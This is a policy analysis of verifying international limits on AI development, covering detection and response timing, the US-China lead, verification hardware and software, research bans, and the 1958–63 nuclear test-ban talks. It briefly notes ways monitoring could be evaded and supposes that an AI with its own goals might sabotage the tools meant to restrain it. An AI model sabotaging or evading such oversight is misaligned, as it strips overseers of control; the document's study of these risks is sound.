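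| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran pointed out that in the first two rows, a month is longer than the state needs to make the parts, so inspectors could meet their goal and still be too late. He thought the conversion times were realistic, since he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A month is also too short for diplomacy, since it would barely give the agency's staff time to write a report for its Board of Governors, let alone give the Board time to go to the UN Security Council and the Council time to apply pressure. Cochran added that actual inspections were less frequent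 than the goals required, because the agency lacked money and member countries resisted.

Nuclear safeguards can still work despite this, partly because parts for one bomb don't give a country an advantage that others can't counter. Other states still have years to apply sanctions or strengthen their own defenses. Governments might not have that long after discovering a secret AI project. They also have no equivalent of the agency's table. Nuclear engineers know roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, but nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous AI. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges this uncertainty.

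### The time left to respond

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for an AI limit. Let T be the time from the start of a violation until the violator has an advantage that others can no longer answer. Let D be the time it takes to detect the violation, and R the time it takes to respond effectively. The detection lead time is T − D, and the limit works only if

T − D ≥ R.

Suppose T is nine months, D is four and R is three. Inspectors find the violation with five months left, and the response takes three, so there are two months to spare. Now suppose AI starts to improve faster and T halves to four and a half months. Inspectors still take four months to find the violation, which leaves only half a month for a three-month response, so the limit fails.

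If T falls from nine months to four and a half, the inspectors would have to do much more than halve D, the time they take to find a violation. The response takes three months, so the longest they can take falls from six months to one and a half, a quarter as long. If T falls to three months, the response alone takes all the available time, and even instant detection would be only just fast enough.

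In practice D varies from case to case. Suppose inspectors visit every two months, and each visit has an even chance of revealing an ongoing violation. If they have six months to find a violation, they make three visits and have an 87.5% chance of finding it in time. If they have only one and a half months, there is a 25% chance that no visit falls within that period, and the chance of timely detection drops to 37.5%. With the same inspections, a limit that was a reasonable deterrent becomes a poor one.

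T is also uncertain, and planning for its average would be a mistake. If D is four months, R is three, and T is equally likely to be four, nine or fourteen, the limit fails a third of the time, when T is four. This is true even though the average T, nine months, is two months longer than D and R combined.

Governments control R more directly than T, but they may underestimate it. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States took almost eight months to begin its own atmospheric tests. A government also has to persuade others that the violation happened. Roberts observes that allies often doubted American evidence of cheating, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that other governments may prefer to argue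 about the evidence, because accepting it would oblige them to act. A two-month dispute over evidence would use up the whole margin in the first example.

### Large training runs

Inspectors have a fair chance of detecting a large training run early enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that such a run takes chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

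How much time inspectors have depends on where the violator starts, as it does with nuclear material. A state that must still build a data center resembles one with low-enriched uranium, because it has many months of conspicuous work ahead. A state that already has the chips in a declared data center, doing permitted work, resembles one with plutonium metal. With 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example of a compute threshold, it could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With a million chips it would take three days, and monthly inspections would probably come too late to catch the run in progress.

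Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that a system that finds a banned run only after the violator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". While the run is under way, other states can demand that it stop, and an unfinished model is worth much less than a finished one. Once the run is over, the model is a file that the violator can promise to delete, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that no copy was left. Daley therefore wants the chips to produce evidence during training of what they are doing, and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Penalties would increase in steps and might include extra inspections or suspended access to markets.

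Daley's distinction is right about prevention but slightly understates what can be done afterward. A copied model still needs chips to run, and it needs a great many to do large-scale research. Other states could cut off chip supplies or insist that the violator shut down data centers. Containing an existing capability is harder than preventing one, but T would not necessarily end when the run finished.

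Checking during training also requires more access than checking afterward. Daley warns that a series of apparently harmless reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A monthly total reveals less than a continuous record. Faster checking therefore requires a government to expose more to its rival, which may make it less willing to sign an agreement.

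### Automated AI research

With automated AI research, inspectors may have no large training run to look for. AI systems searching for better training methods can learn a lot from small experiments, each well below a compute threshold, on chips that would be busy anyway. Daley notes that some models also gain new abilities when they use more computation to work through a problem, without a new training run. So it may be unclear when a violation began, and D could be long.

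T could be short at the same time, because each improvement helps to produce the next. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers scenarios in which fully automated research leads to frequent leaps in ability. In the most worrying ones, leaps at least as large as the one made by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better at hacking than its predecessors, would come every week or even every day. IFP also says that full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate, and that independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

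If the worrying scenarios are right, T may be only weeks, and no inspection can make up for a three-month response. Governments would have to either shorten R, by agreeing in advance what each may do after a violation so they don't have to negotiate then, or lengthen T, by drawing the legal line further from the danger. For example, a treaty could forbid AI systems to run research experiments without human approval. A violator would have to break that rule long before it fully automated its research. But inspectors would have more to check, because the rule would cover many more ordinary projects.

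### Why the country in the lead needs faster checking

T also depends on which country cheats, because the United States starts ahead of China. IFP put the American lead at about eight months in August 2026, which agrees with a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI gave each AI model an overall ability score based on tasks of varying difficulty, plotted the scores by release date, and drew a trend line for each country. The Chinese line ran about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only two months behind.

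In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models at designing web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had upset estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But Kimi was far behind at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Hacking and AI research are more relevant to estimating T than web page design is.

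Later estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. Mozilla found a gap of four months for models that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, with export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models holding Chinese companies back. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Some of this movement comes from the way companies release models. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress becomes visible in steps, so the apparent gap changes with every launch.

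Other reports compare scores instead of dates. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure can't be converted into months, because making up the last 3% might take a few weeks or a year. All these comparisons also rely mainly on released models, while an agreement would have to cover whatever each country has in its laboratories.

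To see how the gap affects T, suppose that an advantage becomes unanswerable when one country is 14 months of progress ahead (an invented number). Suppose also that both countries have agreed to stop, but one secretly continues at today's pace. With an eight-month lead, the United States would need six more months, while China would need 22 months, eight to catch up and 14 to get far enough ahead. If a response takes three months, China has to detect American cheating within three months, while the United States has up to 19 months to detect Chinese cheating.

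In this example, China needs faster inspections than the United States does, although American debate mostly concerns whether China would cheat. China also has more reason to care about the exact size of the American lead, because the time it has to detect a violation falls from seven months if the lead is four months to two months if the lead is nine.

The 19-month figure makes the American position look safer than it is. A country that is behind can often advance faster than the leader by learning from the leader's published work or training on the outputs of its models. IFP warns that the lead could disappear quickly if China stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the example, a theft that closed the gap would cut China's T from 22 months to 14.

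IFP wants the United States to lengthen its lead, perhaps to more than two years, by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It argues that this would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. A longer lead would also leave China less time to respond if the United States cheated. In the example, China already cannot respond effectively to a two-year lead, so no inspection could protect it. Daley argues that if a large lead would bring a lasting advantage, the country that expects to have it gains little from an agreement that warns its rival. The best time to agree on monitoring may therefore be while neither country is sure that its lead would last.

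### How waiting makes the job harder

AI keeps improving while governments wait for better tools, so a limit adopted later starts closer to the capability they are worried about. A violator then has less progress left to make, so T is shorter. Suppose a year's wait reduces T from nine months to six. Checks that take four months would originally have left five months for a three-month response, but now they leave only two. The tools have to bring D down to three months for the limit to work at all, and to one month to restore the original two-month margin.

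Waiting can also make violations harder to find. IFP says that the computation needed to reach a given capability may be falling by a factor of at least ten each year. If it fell tenfold a year for two years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁴. Training it in 29 days would then require 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example instead of 100,000. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites in less time. Because of these efficiency gains, Scher and colleagues expect models trained at any fixed threshold to become more capable. They also warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely it becomes that AI chips will spread and that AI will start to speed up its own development.

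So a tool that is good enough for this year's limit may not be good enough for the same limit two years later. It makes sense for governments to wait for better tools only if D falls faster than T. That could happen, especially if today's methods are very slow and a modest investment would cut detection time from a year to a month.

Limits-first advocates still have to show that cheating would be detected in time, because an early limit with slow checks can fail just as a late limit with faster checks can. If a limit began today with T at nine months and detection took eight, only one month would remain for a response that takes three. If detection took ten months, inspectors would find the violation after it had succeeded. Such a limit may also give the complying country a false sense of security. Soviet biologists worked on banned weapons for many years before the evidence was good enough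 for anyone to act on.

This comparison leaves out one advantage of an early limit, which is that it slows the progress that shortens T if countries obey it. Suppose the limit halves the rate at which T falls, so that after a year T is seven and a half months instead of six. Detection within four months would then leave three and a half months, still just enough for the response. But the limit has this effect only if it covers what is driving progress. A cap on the size of training runs wouldn't stop developers from learning to do more with smaller ones, so T would keep shrinking. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also restricts research into better AI algorithms, although such research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a large training run.

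## How long would better verification tools take, and could AI outrun them?

Waiting for better verification tools only makes sense if someone is building them and will finish before AI advances beyond what the tools can check. In August 2026, IFP judged that most of the promising tools had no working prototype yet. But engineers know roughly how the tools should work, and researchers have published estimates of how long the remaining work would take.

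### How the unfinished tools would work

An inspector in a data center can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The operator could prove which by revealing its code, data and models, but it wants to keep these from a rival. Each of the unfinished tools is meant to let inspectors learn what they need to know about the chips' work without seeing that material.

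The simplest tool is metering, which uses power meters to record how much electricity the chips use and devices called network taps to pick up the data passing between them. Training a large model leaves a recognizable pattern, because thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange updates to the model. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3.1, the data center's power use sometimes jumped by tens of megawatts in an instant, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI. Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, takes smaller groups of chips, and the groups hardly need to communicate with each other.

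Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors first see the code briefly, watch the operator run an approved job, such as answering questions with a known model on 128 chips, and record the readings. Software would then compare new readings with the recorded ones, and inspectors would ask to see the code again only if they stopped matching. This could support a broad claim, such as "these chips are running existing models and not training new ones", but could not show what the models were working on. Researchers have had some success at recognizing workloads from such readings, but nobody in those experiments was trying to disguise the workload. A government that controls its own chips could probably hide some training if it accepted a modest loss of speed.

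Operators could also make large training runs impractical by grouping the chips in pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The pods could still send out text answers, but they could not share the much larger volume of data that training requires. Inspectors would only have to check the network equipment and keep cameras on it. However, slow connections would also hamper image and video generation, and developers keep getting better at training over them.

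Re-running a sample of the work can prove more. It would go like this:

1. During a training run, the operator regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, along with the data, settings and random numbers that lead to the next copy.
2. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records, which would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random.
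4. A small data center that both sides trust repeats those stretches and checks whether each one ends at the next saved copy. Only the result leaves the building.

If a fraction f of the records is false, and a re-run always exposes a false record, then n random samples have a probability of 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of catching at least one. If 10% of the records are false, 22 samples give a 90% chance of catching one. If only 1% are false, it takes 230 samples. So inspectors need far fewer chips than the operator has, and they can test detailed claims, for example that the operator trained a model on the agreed data with the agreed code.

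True records show that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors therefore have to add up the verified work and compare it with everything the chips could have done. A country with a million AI chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. With the chips from the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or a little under 10% of the total. Inspectors who can account for only 90% of the month's chip-hours could miss an entire banned run. If the violator spreads the run over a year, it takes up only 0.8% of the country's chip-hours for that year. Honest operators will find it hard to account for their chips that precisely. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

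Chips could also keep the records themselves. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could use a secret key inside the chip to sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). With secure enough chips, an operator could prove that it is running the same model that passed a particular test.

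Chips could even help prove their location. If a chip answers a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of that server, because nothing travels faster than light. This works only if the chip's secret key stays secret, and today's chips may not protect it from a government that has them in its own buildings. Both governments would also have to trust hardware from the other's companies. One way around this is to seal a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof case with an existing AI chip, a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A stricter version would enforce limits as well as verify them, by blocking forbidden work. A rival might abuse that power to shut down lawful work, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

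The last tool is an AI inspector. Both governments would agree on an AI system and let it search the operator's code, logs and research documents. It would return only a minimal answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and its memory would then be erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. It could follow up suspicious findings and apply rules that are hard to reduce to a measurement, such as a ban on new training methods. But both governments would have to believe that the system is competent, that neither of them has biased it, that the operator cannot talk it into a wrong answer and that it has seen all the relevant files. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when AI systems will be capable and reliable enough.

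### What the published estimates cover

Scher and Thiergart give a time estimate for each tool, mostly between one and six years. Their report dates from November 2024, so some of the shorter estimates have already run out. The estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nothing like that has happened, so the missed dates don't show that the estimates were wrong. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the numbers. The estimates cover finding chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that a test used the right model, but not a ban on research.

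Baker and colleagues cover more rules but give no overall date. They ask how inspectors could check the models, data and code involved in uses of AI that take thousands of chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work alone: features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. The three technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until engineers make substantial progress. Installation is also a large job, because inspectors might need millions of devices, one on every chip, for the most precise results. One per rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

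*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centers "within a few years" if they made serious efforts. Its summary table rates such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, the rating for detecting AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe", and the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons improves only from "very limited" to "limited". So the estimate does not cover everything a treaty might restrict. Verifying the data center rules would also require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential computations.

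This estimate is cautious about the technology. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that governments will want to check even secret military uses. If any of these assumptions is wrong, verification gets easier. But the estimate is optimistic in assuming "serious efforts". The three reports also have overlapping contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aaron Scher helped write both the MIRI and the Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the one with six layers.

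### Who is building the tools in 2026

The effort so far looks small. IFP says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Scher and Thiergart class a tool as moderately difficult if fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary innovations in a year. If a tool took 200 experts a year, it would occupy the whole field for four years. Funding is short too. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, while IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

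Some verification tools are already being built and tested. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two pilots in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In the first, Amodo is building a system that uses network taps and re-runs a sample of the work done by a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the second, the startup Lucid Computing has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of test, but monitoring a few racks is still far from monitoring a country with a million chips, many of them in undeclared buildings.

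Chinese researchers are also taking part. On 24 November, Chinese, American and other authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments. It distinguishes methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how to do research on them that both sides can trust. Joint research matters because officials in Beijing are unlikely to let a device into their data centers if only Americans have built and tested it. Shih and colleagues say the methods "vary in maturity", and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies.

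IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry, to decide what the tools must prove, set a deadline for each, and keep the work on schedule. The consortium would also build a data center where inspectors could verify all the work. Another proposal is a contest in which teams would receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one. The contest would expose weak points and provide some evidence about the probability of detection, the p in the compliance formula, which is currently a guess.

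### Would the tools be ready in time?

Forecasts of automated AI research differ by several years. Every forecaster in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. IFP also cites a simple model by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

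The table compares these forecasts with when the tools would be ready if governments started a serious effort in January 2027 or January 2029, assuming Scher and Thiergart's estimates are right. All dates are in January.

| Tool | Estimated time | Ready if work starts in 2027 | Ready if work starts in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and network sensors | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 | 2030–2032 |
| Re-running a sample of the work | 1–5 years | 2028–2032 | 2030–2034 |
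| Sealed monitoring processors (FlexHEG) | 2–5 years | 2029–2032 | 2031–2034 |
| A data center both sides trust | 1–6 years | 2028–2033 | 2030–2035 |

In the fast forecast, AI companies automate their research at the end of 2027. None of the tools would be ready by then, although the sensors might be ready within weeks afterward. If companies automate their research at the end of 2028 instead, some of the tools could be ready, but only if the work goes about as well as Scher and Thiergart think it can.

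The slow forecast leaves much more time. If AI reaches METR's 99% in January 2032, the sensors are ready at least two years early, and the sealed processors arrive by then at the latest. Only the trusted data center might be late, by up to a year. A late data center would also delay re-running, because inspectors need somewhere to do it. But if the effort starts in 2029, only the sensors are sure to be ready by January 2032. Governments therefore have time to spend a few years building the tools under the slow forecast, but even then they don't have time to wait two years before starting.

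These dates are less precise than they look. Replacing the best researchers and automating 99% of research tasks are different milestones, and the last 1% of tasks might hold up progress for years. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. It has also revised its forecast quickly. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that automated researchers would arrive before 2029. Such a large revision is a reason not to treat the new date as settled, but it also shows that a schedule that seemed comfortable can suddenly become too slow.

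The comparison is also slightly too favorable to the tools, because governments would need them before research is automated. Governments would have to negotiate access, install the equipment and find its early faults while a violation would still progress slowly enough for them to stop it.

### How a working tool can become obsolete

Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI or in development methods would make it less effective. Compute thresholds would become outdated fastest. Suppose negotiators choose a limit of 10²⁶ operations and then wait three years for verification tools. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two thirds each year. After three years, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ operations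 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A developer could train it in 29 days with some 3,700 chips instead of 100,000, using about 5 megawatts of power instead of 130. At IFP's faster rate of a tenfold reduction each year, 100 chips would be enough, using about as much power as 100 American homes.

That last project would be far too small for the tools Baker and colleagues describe, which are meant to detect thousands of chips. Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and smaller sites and interfere with more harmless work. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can permanently keep everyone below a fixed level of computation or capability. They think verification should instead monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can prepare defenses before its abilities spread. This aim is more modest but more durable, since whoever has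 the most chips will probably still have the most capable models after algorithms improve.

A threshold on training also misses abilities that come from computation after training. Amodo's first example of a claim the tools should be able to prove is that a set of chips is doing only inference, which would miss these abilities too. A data center could pass this test while running thousands of automated researchers that read, plan and write code, as long as their experiments ran elsewhere. It would help more to prove another of Amodo's examples, that the model a company uses for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests.

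AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, according to a 2026 update in MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report. So even a perfect proof that a company ran the right test on the right model might reveal little about whether the model is dangerous.

More capable AI would also make the tools harder to secure. According to Scher and Thiergart, the highest standard of data center security now assumes an attack with roughly the abilities of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. If AI systems matched human experts, a major government might put the equivalent of 100,000 people on such an attack. Engineers can update software against new threats, but replacing hardware in millions of chips is slow. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to try to design tools today that could withstand superintelligence.

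Automation weakens even the checks that use no new technology. Hundreds of people usually help build a leading model, and each might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If AI does most of the work, a secret project might need only some managers and data center staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could train the AIs doing this work to report violations, although someone determined to cheat could remove that training.

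### What a limit on research would require

Thresholds would go out of date more slowly if a treaty also restricted research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such a restriction. The main difficulty is that research can use very little compute. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ threshold, and one of the chips in the earlier example could perform that many operations in 29 days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

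Inspectors would still have some advantages. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need more chips to find out which are worth using. Few people can advance the field, probably tens of thousands at most. Most people and companies also obey the law. Scher guesses that if such research became a crime, total effort on it might fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This is speculative, but it suggests that a ban could slow research a good deal even if inspectors missed many violations.

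Scher lists 28 possible measures. Under a regime built from them, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to declare themselves and register their research plans. AI reviewers would screen their code, experiment records and documents for banned work, and full-time auditors might work in their offices, as federal inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Other software would check the work of AI models running in monitored data centers for banned research.

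Another measure would catch secret research when someone tried to use it. A group with a small hidden cluster might discover a better way to train models but still need a large data center to use it fully. Inspectors would review the code for training runs in monitored data centers and check that every method was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This would limit what a hidden laboratory could gain from its discoveries, at least until it could train a dangerous model on its own chips.

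All this is much more intrusive than limiting large training runs. Inspectors would look at ideas and documents as well as machines, and Scher warns that governments could abuse the system to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Negotiators would also have to define the banned research, which Scher does not attempt. Defining it is hard because nobody can be sure in advance what research will lead to.

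Timing matters most here because violations will be harder to detect once AI can do AI research. Until then, a violator needs both skilled people and chips, and inspectors can look for either. After that, a violator needs only chips and a copy of the right model. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for this reason, and suggests stopping companies from building models that can do AI research. One illustrative rule would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. But evaluators cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and such a rule would come late. IFP reports that Anthropic's models already outperform people, given the same amount of time, at one research task, which is speeding up the training of an AI model. Governments would have to keep existing models like these away from hidden chips, as well as restrict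 new ones.

### Could AI help the tools catch up?

The AI that makes verification harder could also help build the tools for it. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. Verification needs a lot of comparable work, such as writing secure software, proving that it has no flaws and looking for ways to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart expect research and development to take most of the time for most tools, so faster research could make the tools available considerably sooner.

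But AI can't speed up every part equally. Suppose a tool needs two years of research and one year of manufacturing and installation. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the total falls from three years to one and a half. If it makes the research a hundred times as fast, the total is still slightly more than a year. Neither figure includes the time two governments would take to agree on the device. They would also have to check the AI's work carefully, because a system with goals of its own might sabotage the tools meant to restrain it.

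AI will also be most useful for verification research at about the time it can do most other AI research, and companies have much stronger commercial reasons to use it for that other research. For AI to help the tools catch up, companies would have to set aside some of their best models and chips for verification early on. The people who signed the July letter work at the companies that could do this.

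### Could a slowdown give the tools time?

Another response to the timing problem is to slow AI down so that the tools can catch up. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to control AI are short of time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the United States and China can help create more time. MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up with AI's capabilities if an international agreement slowed progress.

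The slowdown needed depends on the forecast. If AI would otherwise outgrow the tools in one year, it has to advance at a third of its normal speed for tools that take three years to develop, and at a fifth for tools that take five. Under the slow forecast, which allows five years, tools that take three need no slowdown. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would turn one year into two or three, which might be just enough for the sensors but probably not for a trusted data center.

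An early slowdown could be cruder and need less sophisticated checking, so slowing AI down to build verification tools need not be circular. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that we may have only a few years and should immediately stop building AI chips and the factories that make them. In the testimony, recorded by openparliament.ca, he called this more robust than a complicated system of technical verification. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips, so checking that production had stopped would be much easier than checking what millions of existing chips are doing.

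But crude limits can restrict harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it, since governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. Better tools would allow narrower limits that spare uses such as medical research, so a government that values those uses highly has a sound reason to want the tools, whatever it thinks of its rival.

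Krueger's halt would have the same weakness as a cap on training runs, because developers could keep improving their algorithms. If it lasted three years and algorithms improved at the slower of the two rates above, a given number of chips could accomplish 27 times as much at the end as at the beginning. The engineers would have gained three years, but their tools would have to detect much smaller projects than the ones they set out to find. To prevent this, the slowdown would also have to cover research on algorithms, which is the limit the tools are least ready to verify.

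## Can a reluctant state use the demand for verification as a veto?

Even if engineers finish the verification tools in time, governments still have to agree that the tools are good enough. A government that doesn't want limits can keep saying they aren't, however well the tools do in trials.

No trial can prove that cheating is impossible. If engineers stage 30 mock violations and inspectors catch them all, the inspectors might still miss almost 10% of real violations, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching 300 out of 300 lowers that figure to 1%, but no number of trials brings it to zero. The trials also cover only the tricks that someone thought of trying, and engineers may need years to show that a new trick, which a critic can name in an afternoon, wouldn't work.

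### The test ban talks of 1958 to 1963

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the attempt to ban nuclear tests, which began with the same disagreement about order that now divides people who want AI limits. Soviet diplomats wanted testing to stop before anyone set up a control system, and American diplomats wanted the controls first. An analysis from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, finds little reason to doubt that both sides were sincere. The Americans thought a promise without controls was an empty gesture, while Soviet officials thought inspections without disarmament amounted to espionage.

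In July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev had at first refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the two governments never agreed on what the meeting was for. The Soviet side thought the experts would settle the details of a treaty that was sure to follow, while the American side wanted them to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

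Underground explosions were the hard part because they look much like earthquakes on a seismometer. The experts had data from only one contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion in Nevada. They planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The Soviet delegation suggested 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of about 170, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

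This agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new tests in Nevada had made the problem look much harder. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number turned out to be about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could detect. There is no sign that he did so deliberately, but politicians received his figures when they had to decide.

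Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that if a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity (the "big hole"), the rock around it would spring back instead of cracking, and the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300. This effect is called cavity decoupling. Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend its time inventing ways around one. But Hans Bethe, one of the leading American supporters of a ban, helped present the theory to them, and experiments with conventional explosives later confirmed the effect, though the reduction was less than 300-fold.

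It was unclear whether anyone could use the method in practice. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the physicist Robert Bacher calls it very complicated and uncertain, and says it would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters. The United States later tried to dig a much smaller cavity for a 100-ton test explosion, expecting the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had used more time and money than that without starting on the cavity, even though it had no need to hide the work. So a theory from early 1959 still shaped the debate years later, and nobody could dismiss it without an expensive experiment.

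The two sides nevertheless came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. The plan was to ban all tests except small underground ones, which would stop temporarily while scientists from both countries worked on detecting them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that only the number of inspections and the length of the temporary halt were left for the leaders to settle at their summit in May. The deal fell through because the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, not because of doubts about seismology.

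### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963, after the temporary halt in testing had collapsed, the argument had narrowed to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev would accept two or three. Washington had started at 20, come down to between eight and ten, and was now asking for seven. Daley points out that each number was a government's judgement of how much risk it should accept, and that no technical expert had produced either one.

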